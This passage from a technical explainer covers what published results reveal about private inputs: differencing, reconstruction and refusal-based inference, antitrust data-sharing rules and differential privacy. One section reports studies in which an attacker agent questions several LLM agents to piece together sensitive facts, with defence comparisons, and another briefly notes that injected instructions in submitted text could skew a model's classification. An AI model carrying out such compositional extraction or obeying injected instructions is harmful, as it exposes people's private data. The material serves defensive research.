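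Baccarini and colleagues recommend group sizes on this basis. For the total to remove at most 5% of the initial uncertainty about a salary, it should include at least five honest people besides the target. For at most 1%, it should include at least 24. The designers of the Boston study had advised at least five contributors in total. With five contributors, one of whom is curious, only three others hide the target's salary, and the total removes about 7% of the uncertainty.

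These percentages depend on the unit of measurement, though. Expressing the same salaries in units a tenth as large would roughly double the initial uncertainty and halve the percentage, without changing how much anyone learned. The number of bits revealed doesn't depend on the unit, so it is the safer measure.

The figures are also averages, so an unusual result can reveal much more. If the total is 0 and nobody can submit a negative number, everyone submitted 0. *Bluebell* (2024), which presents a logic for proving facts about programs that use randomness, notes that a vote total above zero shows that somebody voted yes. If the total equals the number of voters, everybody did. Baccarini and colleagues found that inputs near either end of the permitted range are less protected than those in the middle.

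### Comparing two results

Suppose a sixth colleague joins and the group calculates its average again. It was 70 thousand for five people and is now 74 thousand for six. Anyone who sees both figures can work out the newcomer's salary:

6 × 74 − 5 × 70 = 94

This is a differencing attack. The attacker needs no accomplices and doesn't have to take part. Rounding offers little protection. If both averages are rounded to the nearest thousand, they still show that the newcomer earns between 88.5 and 99.5 thousand.

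Two results published on the same day for different groups can have the same effect. If the original five publish their average salary and a separate average for the four with permanent contracts, anyone can work out the fifth person's salary. Gambs and colleagues warn that revealing results becomes a bigger problem when several functions use the same private data.

In practice, some people leave between two rounds and others join. Baccarini and colleagues calculated how much the second round reveals about someone whose salary is hidden among those of ten other honest people in each round, assuming that salaries don't change. The table shows this as a percentage of what the first round had already revealed.

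| Share of the others who return | Person takes part in both rounds | Person takes part only in the first |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.1% | 18.0% |
| 50% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| 60% | 23.5% | 52.3% |
| 100% | 0% | The exact salary |

Bringing new participants into the second round reveals more about someone who takes part in both, because each total then gives a separate clue to the same salary, but less about someone who leaves, because the newcomers' unknown salaries obscure the difference between the totals. Baccarini and colleagues therefore suggest replacing about half of the group. If the overlap stays between 40% and 60%, keeping the loss over both rounds below 5% requires seven other honest people instead of five.

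A colleague who sits out the second round can't stop the others from running it. As the last column shows, the more of the others return, the more the second result reveals about the colleague who left.

### Medians, maxima and winning bids

A median or maximum can be one person's exact input, whereas an average mixes all the inputs. The five salaries, in order, are 52, 58, 61, 75 and 104. If the coordinator announces the median, it reveals that somebody earns exactly 61, and colleagues who know roughly who is senior to whom can guess who. The median does hide extreme salaries better than the average, since it would still be 61 if the highest earner made 400. Announcing the maximum reveals the highest salary exactly and an upper limit for all the others.

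False inputs can also help an attacker learn more from a median than from an average. Baccarini and colleagues prove that an attacker can't learn more from an average by choosing a different input, since the attacker can subtract whatever they submitted. Suppose the other four colleagues collude against the one who earns 104. If they submit their true salaries, the median is 61, and they learn only that he earns at least that much. If two of them submit 0 and the other two submit 999, his salary is the median, and the coordinator announces it.

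In a first-price auction, the winner pays the highest bid, so publishing the price reveals the winner's bid exactly. Naming the winner can reveal still more. Sandhu and colleagues designed a way to add up private numbers by holding thousands of auctions with random bids, in which each participant's chance of winning is proportional to their number. The prices alone reveal only the total, but if the auctioneer also names the winners, anyone can count how often each participant won. In a simulation with the numbers 3, 0, 5 and 2, the participants could expect to win 30%, 0%, 50% and 20% of the auctions, and the counts revealed all four numbers correctly in all 300 runs.

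### Prices and yes-or-no answers

If the coordinator sets the price at the midpoint between the buyer's and seller's limits, each side can work out the other's limit. A buyer who would pay up to 900 and sees a price of 800 can calculate that the seller's limit is 2 × 800 − 900 = 700.

The coordinator could instead say only whether a deal is possible. If the buyer asks once, with her true limit of 900, and the answer is yes, she learns that the seller's limit is 900 or less. If his limit could have been any whole number from 0 to 1,023, this rules out only 123 of the 1,024 possibilities.

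But if she can ask repeatedly with false limits, she can halve the possibilities each time. She tries 511 and hears no, so his limit is at least 512. She tries 767 and hears yes, which leaves 512 to 767. She continues with 639 (no), 703 (yes), 671, 687, 695 and 699 (all no), 701 (yes) and 700 (yes). Only 700 is left after these ten questions, because halving 1,024 possibilities ten times leaves one.

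Cryptography can't prevent this, because every answer is a correct result for the input she chose. She can keep searching after a yes because it doesn't oblige her to buy. If it did, she would have to stop at the first yes and could learn much less.

### What a choice or a refusal implies

Even when a coordinator returns only a choice, such as a meeting time, rather than a number, participants can learn about each other's preferences by comparing the choice with their own. Suppose Nina and Omar each rate the inconvenience of three time slots in whole numbers from 0 to 5. The coordinator picks the slot with the lowest total, or the earlier one in a tie. Nina rates nine o'clock 0, ten 3 and eleven 4, and the coordinator picks eleven. Nina can deduce that Omar rated nine 5 and eleven 0, because no other ratings would give eleven a lower total than nine.

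For eleven to beat nine, Omar's cost for nine must exceed his cost for eleven by more than 4. On a scale from 0 to 5, he must have given nine a 5 and eleven a 0. Nina has therefore learned two of his three costs exactly from a single choice. She also knows that he gave ten at least 2, because her own cost for ten was lower than for eleven. With more participants, she could make such inferences only about the others' combined costs.

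The rule for choosing a slot can affect what the answer reveals as much as the costs do. Suppose the coordinator instead looks through 16 slots and returns the earliest one in which both Nina and Omar are free. If Nina is free all day and gets the eleventh slot, she knows that Omar is busy in the first ten and free in the eleventh. This leak scores 5.5 out of 8 on the scale that *CalBench* uses for calendar leakage. If the coordinator had picked at random from the slots in which both were free, Nina would have known for certain only that Omar was free in the chosen one.

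Rankings can leak in the same way. Suppose three friends rank three restaurants, with two points for first place, one for second and none for third. If one friend's last choice wins outright, that friend can infer that both of the others ranked it first. If only one of them had, it would have scored at most three points, and at least one other restaurant would have matched or beaten it. When a friend's favorite wins, the result reveals much less about the others' rankings.

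A coordinator that notices such dangers might refuse to answer, but *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, warns that refusals can themselves reveal sensitive data. In an example it cites from Kobbi Nissim, three people each earn 60 thousand, and an outsider learns that their salaries total 180 thousand. The outsider then asks for the highest salary. The coordinator refuses because the answer would reveal what each person earns. An outsider who knows that the coordinator refuses only for this reason can infer that all three earn 60 thousand, since a higher maximum would not have revealed any particular person's salary.

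If the highest salary had been 80, the coordinator could have said so, because the outsider wouldn't have known who earned it. Only an answer of 60 would reveal everyone's salary, since three people who earn 180 in total, with none above 60, must each earn exactly 60. The outsider can therefore infer all three salaries from the refusal. The coordinator can avoid this by using only the earlier questions and answers to decide whether to respond. It would then refuse to reveal the highest salary whatever it was.

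Baccarini and colleagues point out that even declining to take part can reveal something about a person. If the highest earners usually stay away, coworkers will suspect that anyone who stays away earns a lot.

### Recovering secrets from many inaccurate answers

A coordinator that answers many questions could make every answer slightly wrong. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that this may do little to protect individual inputs. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains their result.

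Suppose a company has 100 employees, and each has a secret recorded as 1 if they have applied for a job elsewhere and 0 if they haven't. An attacker knows other facts about them, such as their ages and departments, and can use these to define groups. The attacker asks how many people in each group have applied elsewhere, and every answer may be wrong by up to 5. Asking about one person is then useless, because the true answer is 0 or 1 and the error can be as large as 5.

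The attacker can still recover at least 80 of the 100 secrets by asking about every possible group. In general, if there are n people and every answer is within E of the truth, the theorem says that 2ⁿ questions are enough to recover all but 4E of the secrets. The attacker looks for any list of 100 zeros and ones that fits every answer to within 5. At least one such list exists, because the true one fits. The proof shows that a list with more than 20 mistakes can't fit:

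1. Suppose a list is wrong about 21 people. It gives some of them a 0 instead of a 1, and the rest a 1 instead of a 0. One of these two sets must contain at least 11 people.
2. Since the attacker asked about every group, one question was about exactly this set.
3. If the list gives all 11 a 0, it predicts an answer of 0, but the true answer is 11. The coordinator's answer was therefore at least 6.
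4. The prediction is wrong by more than 5, so the attacker discards the list. The same reasoning works if the list gives all 11 a 1.

The attacker doesn't need to know which question will expose a bad list, because the set of all questions always includes one that does.

The result also applies to numbers such as salaries. If the coordinator reports the total salary of every group with an error of up to 50 thousand, the attacker's estimates for the 100 employees are wrong by at most 200 thousand altogether, or 2 thousand per person on average.

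The error would have to be at least n/8, or 12.5 in a company of 100, for this guarantee to be no better than guessing each secret by tossing a coin. But nobody can ask 2¹⁰⁰ questions, which is more than a million trillion trillion. Dinur and Nissim also found a practical attack that asks about random groups and needs only about as many questions as there are people. The attacker uses linear programming, a standard way to solve large sets of inequalities, to find values between 0 and 1 that fit the answers, then rounds each to 0 or 1. The number of mistakes grows with the square of the error, so this attack works only if the error is well below √n. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, so an error of a few hundred in each count would defeat it.

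Preventing reconstruction doesn't guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues imagine a coordinator that picks half of the people at random, calculates every answer from their data alone, and scales the results up. No attacker can recover the secrets of the other half, because the answers don't depend on them. But the answers could still expose everyone in the chosen half.

Making only some of the answers inaccurate doesn't solve the problem either. The attack that asks every question works if just 51% of the answers are accurate, and the practical one works if 75% are. But the attacks require questions about many different, overlapping subsets of the group. A histogram, such as the number of people in each salary band, is less useful for the practical attack.

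Reconstruction has also worked in practice. Some of the researchers behind the 2020 explanation recovered data from Diffix, a commercial database system built to prevent such attacks with less noise than the theory suggests is necessary. They report that the US Census Bureau carried out a much larger demonstration in 2018, which led it to adopt differential privacy for data from the 2020 census. *What is Aggregate?* (2021), a draft textbook chapter, describes privacy as a resource that can be used up. A coordinator uses up little of it by announcing one average for five colleagues, but can use it up quickly by letting people ask about any group as often as they like.

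### Harmless answers from several agents

The attacker can also put each question to a different agent. Lahjouji and Colaco distinguish inference, where one response is enough to deduce a secret, from composition, where it takes two or more. They found that controls that check one step at a time address composition less than any other kind of leakage they surveyed.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this with invented company data. In one example, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second has records of which customer bought which medical product, and the third has records of insurance claims. Unlike the assistant that put together an employee's expense report, none of these agents ever has all the facts. But an attacker who questions all three learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol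 test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and infers that he is worried about his heart.

The tests covered 119 scenarios, with both sensitive conclusions and harmless ones that a legitimate user might want. Patil and colleagues gave the attacker, an agent running on Qwen3-32B, a correct plan for each scenario, so that it wouldn't fail just because it didn't know what to ask. They then compared several ways for the other agents to decide whether to answer:

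- In the simplest arrangement, each agent reasons step by step about its own data.
- With a list and history, it also knows which combinations of facts are sensitive and what the attacker has asked it before.
- With intent modelling, which Patil and colleagues call a theory-of-mind defence, it also estimates what the attacker already knows and is trying to find out.
- With self-voting, one agent considers the question several times and refuses if any of its votes is against answering.
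- With group voting, the agents share their records of questions and answers, and a single vote against answering is enough to block the question.

In the table, "blocked" is the share of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed completely. "Useful" is the share of harmless scenarios in which the questioner got the right answer.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B: blocked | Qwen3-32B: useful | Gemini 2.5 Pro: blocked | Gemini 2.5 Pro: useful | GPT-5: blocked | GPT-5: useful |
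|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data only | 31.1% | 68.9% | 34.1% | 65.9% | 70.5% | 63.6% |
| List and history | 29.8% | 64.4% | 39.1% | 73.9% | 92.1% | 64.0% |
| Intent modelling | 88.8% | 57.1% | 96.6% | 52.9% | 94.2% | 61.6% |
| Self-voting | 97.1% | 57.4% | 92.7% | 61.0% | 81.1% | 65.6% |
| Group voting | 86.5% | 70.2% | 89.9% | 69.7% | 88.0% | 66.3% |

With the simplest arrangement, the attacker got at least part of the secret from Qwen3-32B in 68.9% of sensitive scenarios, the same rate at which questioners succeeded in harmless ones. The two rates also match for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that these agents barely distinguished dangerous combinations from safe ones, and that many of the attacker's failures were ordinary mistakes.

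Intent modelling blocked far more attacks, but it made Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 12 or 13 percentage points less useful. Group voting avoided that loss. Neither method was necessary for GPT-5, because the list and history alone raised its blocking rate to 92.1% without making it less useful. Simpler defences may therefore be enough for stronger models, provided somebody can list the sensitive combinations in advance.

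Patil and colleagues also counted how often a defence both blocked a sensitive request and allowed the harmless one paired with it. The highest rate was only 61.8%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro with group voting. The correct plans made the attacker stronger than it might otherwise have been, but it ran on a fairly small model, and a more capable one could infer more from the same answers. Group voting also creates a shared record of the questions every agent has received and the answers it gave, which would be valuable to an attacker.

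Agents can also work in a chain, each passing its output to another. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, derived an upper limit on how much the final output of such a chain can reveal. If agent i has a secret of its own and its output reveals at most εᵢ bits about that secret, the final output of N agents reveals at most

2ᴺ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ᴺ⁻²ε₂ + … + ε_N

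bits about all the secrets together. With five agents that each leak 0.1 bits, the limit is 3.1 bits. Leaks near the start of the chain count most, because the limit doubles their contribution at every later step.

The formula assumes that the secrets are independent of each other. If the agents' public inputs are also unrelated to the secrets, the exponential formula exaggerates the danger of long chains, because standard information theory gives a much lower limit. An agent can't learn more about earlier secrets than the message it receives contains, so the total leak can't exceed the sum of the separate leaks, which is 0.5 bits in this example.

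Asif and Amiri found that longer chains leaked more. With LLaMA-7B agents answering medical questions, their estimate of average leakage roughly doubled, from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five, while the multiplier in their formula for equal leaks rose from 3 to 31. Neither limit covers related secrets. If two people are on the same pay grade, for example, a leak about one person's salary is also a leak about the other's.

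## Rules and noise that limit what the answer reveals

A coordinator can limit what people infer from its answers by following rules about which results to release or by adding random noise to the results. Release rules are easy to explain and keep the published figures exact or nearly so, but each rule blocks only some inferences. Noise can come with a mathematical guarantee that covers every inference about one person, but it makes the answers less accurate, especially for small groups.

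### What each release rule stops

The most common rule is a minimum group size. If the coordinator publishes no average for fewer than five people, two colleagues can't work out each other's salaries by subtraction. The rule doesn't protect one member of a group of five if the other four pool their figures. It also allows the differencing attack, because a group of six and the same group without one member both meet the minimum. Someone who can register false participants can defeat the rule by adding four of them, with known salaries, to a group of one.

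A limit on any one contributor's share blocks totals that mostly reflect a single input. Suppose five firms report sales of 900, 30, 25, 25 and 20 million. Anyone who sees the total of 1,000 million can estimate the largest firm's sales to within about 10%, although five firms contributed. A limit of 25% would block this total and also the colleagues' total, since 104 is 30% of 350. The limit doesn't protect against collusion among contributors of similar size, and everyone can infer from a refusal that somebody exceeds it.

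Rounding hides small differences. If the coordinator rounds to the nearest ten, the averages of 70 for five colleagues and 74 for six are both published as 70, and the newcomer could earn anything from 15 to 125 thousand. But a participant who can resubmit her input can still work out the exact total. The first colleague raises her reported salary from 52 until the published average jumps from 70 to 80, which happens at 77. The true average is then 75 and the total 375, so the others earn 298 between them, which is what she would have learned from the exact average.

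A delay protects facts that go out of date, such as this week's prices or a buyer's deadline. It does little to protect salaries, because someone who earned 104 last quarter probably still does.

Fixed membership means the coordinator publishes a new result only for the same group as before. This prevents anyone from working out the number of a person who joins or leaves, but it doesn't hide a change in one member's number. If the average salary of five colleagues rises from 70 to 72 thousand and everyone knows that only one of them got a raise, everyone can work out that the raise was 10 thousand.

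A cap on the number of questions limits reconstruction and searches for a hidden price. A buyer who halves the range each time needs ten yes-or-no questions to find a seller's limit between 0 and 1,023, and still has 128 possibilities left after three. The cap doesn't stop a single question from revealing too much. It also fails if the buyer can open several accounts or question several coordinators, each with its own cap.

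These rules work better together, but somebody has to anticipate the attack. They also can't account for what a reader already knows.

### Firms that share a coordinator

Competition law shows how such release rules work in practice, because regulators have had to decide which exchanges of data among rivals to allow. Its purpose, however, is to protect customers from the contributors, not to protect the contributors' figures. Rival firms that send their prices to the same third party, and use what comes back to set new prices, may be colluding without speaking to each other. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the coordinator as the hub.

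For years, American firms could look to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* (1996). These described a "safety zone" for written surveys of health-care prices and wages. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission promised not to challenge a survey, except in extraordinary circumstances, if it met these conditions:

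- A third party, such as a trade association or university, managed it.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each statistic, and none accounted for more than 25% of it by weight.
- Recipients couldn't identify what any particular provider charged or paid.

The last condition directly requires output privacy, and the numbers before it are a rough way to achieve it. The agencies would weigh the benefits of an exchange outside the zone against its harm to competition, rather than treat it as automatically illegal. They considered exchanges of future prices very likely to be anticompetitive.

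The Justice Department withdrew the policy on February 3, 2023. According to the American Action Forum's *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements*, the department called it "overly permissive" on subjects such as information sharing. The law firm Steptoe's *The DOJ Withdraws Three Outdated Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements* notes that the policy had mattered well beyond health care and that the department did not replace it with specific guidance.

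A case against Agri Stats shows why averages worried the department. American meat processors sent the company their costs, output and prices, and it sent back reports comparing them with their rivals. The complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), describes the reports as "loosely anonymized". It quotes the head of one chicken producer telling investors in 2009 that information from Agri Stats showed "nobody's going to ramp up" production. He could conclude that his company didn't need to expand either without seeing any particular rival's figures.

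The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on the case explains that even averages and anonymous figures can reduce competition, especially when they are recent, detailed and reliable. A firm is less likely to cut prices if it expects rivals to notice quickly and follow. The department adds that a trusted third party who audits the data can increase the danger, because firms are then more confident in the figures. A coordinator that computes correctly and checks its inputs could therefore make collusion easier.

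The plaintiffs' economist, Marc Rysman, estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% when processors stopped taking part. He also found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that Agri Stats showed to be low as they were to cut one that it showed to be high. The case settled before these findings could be tested at trial.

### What the RealPage settlement allows

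A coordinator can give rivals a recommendation instead of a statistic, as RealPage does with software that suggests rents to landlords. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that the company used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors and designed the software to align landlords' prices. RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing.

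Under the settlement, RealPage's software may generally use only the landlord's own data and public information when it recommends a rent. To train the software's models, RealPage may use other landlords' confidential data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. The settlement treats data as free of active leases once they are 16 months old, because only about 7% of American leases run longer than a year. Even then, RealPage may train only one of the three existing models on other landlords' rents, the one that predicts whether a tenant will renew after the landlord has approved a renewal offer.

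The models also can't learn local patterns from these data. The three existing models are allowed to distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, and future models aren't allowed to distinguish between any areas within the country. Narrow exceptions apply to new properties without enough history and to some old survey data.

The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) bars RealPage from passing one landlord's confidential data to another through its pricing software, "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age". Except for the old survey data, pooling a landlord's figures with others' does not make them safe to share, however large the group. The table compares these terms with the 1996 policy and the Agri Stats settlement.

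| | 1996 safety zone | RealPage settlement | Agri Stats settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest contributors | Five | No number makes sharing acceptable | Three, for statistics covering at least half of a segment's sales |
| Largest share | 25% | No limit makes sharing acceptable | 70%, for the same statistics |
| Age of data | Over 3 months | At least 12 months and no active leases, for training only | 45 days on average; 90 days after a production decision |
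| Prices | Allowed | One model may train on old rents | Sales reports banned; a subsidiary may sell broader price reports |

The Agri Stats numbers give contributors much weaker protection than the 1996 rule did. If three processors account for 70%, 20% and 10% of a total, the second can subtract its own figure, and 87.5% of what remains is the largest firm's. The settlement relies on other safeguards, such as a ban on naming participants and a requirement to sell most reports to anyone who wants them, including meat buyers. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* objects that processors could evade the restrictions by posting sensitive information on a public website.

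The RealPage settlement also had critics. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the government was still defending it in court on May 1, 2026. By July, a Department of Justice (2026) settlement with a landlord referred to the RealPage judgment as "entered". Renters brought separate claims against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026).

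No new safety zone existed by the fall of 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the two agencies were revising their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that state claims against RealPage and three landlords were still going ahead in November, and that an appeals court revived a lawsuit in July against Atlantic City hotels over a shared pricing platform. The court considered it enough at this early stage to allege that the hotels gave the platform current confidential data, knew that their competitors did the same, and followed its recommendations at a very high rate.

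None of those three facts depends on whether one hotel could see another's data. Running the platform under encryption or adding noise to its recommendations would protect the inputs but leave the allegation largely intact. Firms that want a private coordinator to combine their prices therefore need to consider both what the result reveals and how they will use it. In September 2026, a Justice Department official similarly advised companies to know what data go into a pricing tool and where its outputs go.

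### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces guesses about particular attacks with a limit on how much any one input can affect the published result. Suppose D and D′ are two sets of inputs that differ only in one person's input, and M is the procedure that turns inputs into a published result. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

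Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller value of ε (epsilon) makes the guarantee stronger. At ε = 1, changing one person's input can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. Suppose an attacker knows every other salary and thinks the fifth colleague is equally likely to earn 52 or 104. After seeing the result, the attacker can be at most 73% sure of either figure. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 52.5%.

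The definition requires randomness. A procedure that always publishes the exact average fails for every ε, because an average of 70 is certain with one set of salaries and impossible with another.

For numbers, the standard method is the Laplace mechanism. It first finds the sensitivity Δ, the most that one person can change the result. It then adds random noise z with the probability density

p(z) = (1/2b) · exp(−|z|/b), where b = Δ/ε

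The noise is most likely to be near zero, and larger values are exponentially rarer. The scale b is the average size of the error. One person can shift the true result by at most Δ, which changes the probability density of any published number by a factor of at most exp(Δ/b) = e^ε, as the definition requires.

Salaries have no natural upper limit, so the coordinator first clips them to a fixed range, such as 0 to 200 thousand, and counts anything higher as 200. One person can then change the average of n salaries by at most 200/n thousand. At ε = 1, this gives:

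| People | Noise scale b, in thousands | 95% of results are within |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 120 thousand |
| 50 | 4 | 12 thousand |
| 500 | 0.4 | 1.2 thousand |

The 500 employees of a medium-sized company get a useful average, but the five colleagues do not. Their published figure has only a 22% chance of falling within 10 thousand of the true average of 70 thousand, and a 9% chance of being negative. They could reduce the noise to a scale of 1 thousand by choosing ε = 40, but this would leave them with no practical protection, because the guarantee would then allow one person's input to make a result e⁴⁰ (more than 200 quadrillion) times as likely.

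A narrower range helps a little. If the colleagues clip salaries at 100, the noise scale falls to 20. The fifth colleague's 104 then counts as 100, which lowers the average only from 70 to 69.2. The colleagues have to choose the limit without looking at the salaries, because a limit based on the highest salary would reveal something about that salary.

The noise also defeats the differencing attack on the sixth colleague. An attacker who converts the two averages back into totals also multiplies their noise, so the resulting estimate is 94 plus two separate errors, each with a scale of 200 thousand.

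The guarantee holds even if everyone else colludes. But it covers one person's input at a time, so two people whose salaries always move together are protected only at the level of 2ε. It also doesn't hide facts about the group. If a survey of 500 employees shows that managers earn about 150, readers will guess that a particular manager does too, whether or not that manager took part.

### How repeated answers add up

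Each answer weakens the privacy guarantee. If a coordinator answers k questions, each with ε-differential privacy, the combined answers satisfy kε-differential privacy. The e^ε factors in the definition multiply, so their exponents add.

If the five colleagues received a fresh answer at ε = 1 each time they asked for the average, they could remove the noise by averaging the answers. After 10,000 answers, the standard deviation of the error would be about 0.6 thousand. Four of them could then subtract their own salaries and estimate the fifth's to within about 3 thousand. The total ε would be 10,000, and the guarantee would have become meaningless long before that point.

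A coordinator can avoid this attack by storing its first answer and repeating it, which reveals nothing more. For different questions, it needs a privacy budget, a limit on total ε. With a budget of 1 and ten questions about the average pay of 500 people, it could allot 0.1 to each, and the noise scale would rise from 400 to 4,000. When the budget runs out, the coordinator stops answering. If each question's share is fixed in advance, this refusal reveals nothing, because it depends only on the number of questions.

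Mathematicians can prove a lower total for long series of questions if they allow a small probability δ that the limit fails. One such formula is

ε_total = ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With 100 questions at ε = 0.1 and δ of one in a million, the total is about 6.3, compared with 10 by simple addition. For ten questions, simple addition gives the lower figure. Either way, somebody has to keep track of the total. If the participants give the same salaries to three coordinators, each with a budget of 1, the salaries are protected only at ε = 3 against someone who reads all the answers.

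### Who adds the noise

In the central model, the coordinator adds the noise, so either it or something like a trusted execution environment acting for it must see the exact total. Participants who don't trust any coordinator can instead add noise to their own inputs before sending them, which is called the local model. Each salary then needs noise with a scale of 200 thousand, because changing one person's salary can change what that person sends by that much.

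The errors partly cancel when the coordinator averages the noisy salaries, but the remaining error shrinks slowly as more people take part. With n people, local noise leaves an error √n times as large as central noise does, or about 22 times as large for 500 people. The local model needs 250,000 people to match the accuracy of the central model with 500.

Cryptography offers an alternative, known as the distributed model. Several servers that hold shares of the salaries can each add noise to the hidden total before they publish it. If each of three servers adds the full amount of noise, the result stays protected even when two of them collude and subtract their own. In a masked sum, the participants can supply the noise themselves. Each of the n participants draws two numbers from a gamma distribution with shape 1/n and scale 200/ε, subtracts one from the other, and adds the difference to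 their salary. The sum of these differences has exactly the same Laplace distribution as the noise a trusted coordinator would have added.

| Who adds the noise | Whom participants must trust | Error for 5 people | Error for 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each participant, in full | Nobody else | 126 | 12.6 |
| The coordinator | The coordinator | 57 | 0.57 |
| Three servers, each in full | At least one server | 98 | 0.98 |
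| All participants, a piece each | The other participants to add their pieces | 57 | 0.57 |

The errors are standard deviations of the average, in thousands, at ε = 1. For large groups, the distributed methods are nearly as accurate as a trusted coordinator, and nobody learns the exact total. Their weakness is that participants may drop out, skip their piece of the noise, or pool their pieces and subtract them. If up to half of the 500 participants might do this, everyone can add twice as many pieces, which increases the error from 0.57 to 0.8 thousand. Masked sums work with whole numbers, so a real system needs a whole-number version of the noise.

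No arrangement lets the five colleagues learn an accurate total while hiding each salary. Cryptography changes who could see the exact total, but it doesn't reduce the noise needed to hide one salary among five.

### Choosing among options

An average is still useful when noise makes it slightly wrong, but noise can ruin a decision. If a buyer would pay 80 and a seller would accept 75, the midpoint is 77.5, and noise that shifts the price by more than 2.5 in either direction loses the deal. A small error can also make a meeting time unusable.

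The exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007, instead picks one of the permitted options at random and favors the better ones. Each option o has a score u(o), and the probability of choosing it is

Pr[o] = exp(ε · u(o)/2Δ) / Σ exp(ε · u(o′)/2Δ)

where the sum runs over all options o′ and Δ is the most that one person can change any score. The 2 is there because one person can affect the result twice, by raising an option's own weight and by lowering the weights of the others.

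Suppose ten people rate the inconvenience of three time slots from 0 to 5, as Nina and Omar did. The score is the total inconvenience with a minus sign, and one person can change it by at most 5. At ε = 1, each slot's weight is exp(−total/10):

| Slot | Total inconvenience | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine | 10 | 0.368 | 69% |
| Ten | 20 | 0.135 | 25% |
| Eleven | 35 | 0.030 | 6% |

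The group gets its best slot about two-thirds of the time. With 100 people and totals ten times as large, it would get the best slot more than 99.99% of the time, because one person's ratings would matter much less.

For Nina and Omar alone, the choice is close to random. If Omar rates the slots 5, 2 and 0, the totals are 5, 5 and 4, and the probabilities are 32%, 32% and 36%. Nina can no longer deduce his ratings when the coordinator picks eleven, but the coordinator has hardly taken them into account. The same applies to a price between one buyer and one seller, because a good price has to depend heavily on both limits, which differential privacy forbids.

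### Summaries written by language models

A coordinator that reads free text can reduce the text to counts, add Laplace noise to them, and let a language model write the summary from the noisy counts. It needs the counts because Laplace noise can be added only to numbers. Differential privacy still holds after any further processing that doesn't use the original inputs, so nothing the model writes can weaken the guarantee.

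Suppose 500 employees each describe their complaints about work:

1. A model reads each description separately and assigns up to three topics from a fixed list.
2. The coordinator counts how often each topic occurs. Replacing one description can lower three counts by 1 and raise three others by 1, so the sensitivity is 6.
3. At ε = 1, it adds noise with a scale of 6 to every count, including the zeros, and drops topics with a noisy count below 30.
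4. Another model receives only the remaining topics and noisy counts, and writes the summary.

A topic that 120 people raised will usually appear with a count between about 102 and 138. A topic that only one person raised has less than a 1% chance of appearing. The summary loses details that don't fit the list. Capturing those details is much of the reason for using a language model, but they are also the most likely to identify someone.

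The first step has to handle each description separately. If one model read them all together, a participant could write instructions that changed how the model classified everyone else's complaints. One input could then alter every count, and noise with a scale of 6 would be far too small.

In 2025, Google researchers published Urania, a system that groups chatbot conversations into clusters, extracts keywords under differential privacy, and has a language model write summaries from the keywords. In the designers' tests, it resisted attempts to extract information about individual conversations better than a similar system without noise did.

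Another approach applies the exponential mechanism to each word. A language model gives every possible next token a score and picks one at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the scores, so ordinary text generation already has the right form. The coordinator runs the model once for each participant's text, clips the scores to between −c and c, averages them over the n participants, and draws the next token from the average. Changing one text changes an averaged score by at most 2c/n, so at the standard sampling temperature of 1 each token costs

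ε = 4c/n

With c = 5 and 500 participants, each token adds 0.04 to the privacy loss, so a 100-token summary has a loss of 4 by simple addition. At this size, the method also runs the model 500 times per token, which makes it much slower than counting topics. With five participants, the same summary has a privacy loss of 400. Five people who want a language model to summarize their dispute therefore can't get meaningful differential privacy from either method. They have to rely on release rules, a fixed reply format, or their willingness to let the others learn something.

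## Whether participants report truthfully and the coordinator follows the rules

Keeping inputs private does not ensure that they are true. A participant may submit a false report if they can gain from it, and a coordinator may announce a false result if nobody can see its work.

Under the midpoint price rule, a buyer or seller can gain by reporting falsely. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 900 and a seller would accept as little as 700. If both report honestly, they trade at 800 and each gains 100. If only the buyer lies and reports 760, the price falls to 730 and she gains 170. But if the seller also lies and reports 840, the coordinator finds no price that fits both reports, and they lose the combined gain of 200.

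Secrecy removes one reason for the buyer to lie, the fear that somebody will use her true limit against her later. But she still gains from reporting 760, because that lowers the price whether or not the report is encrypted.

### What no coordinator can guarantee

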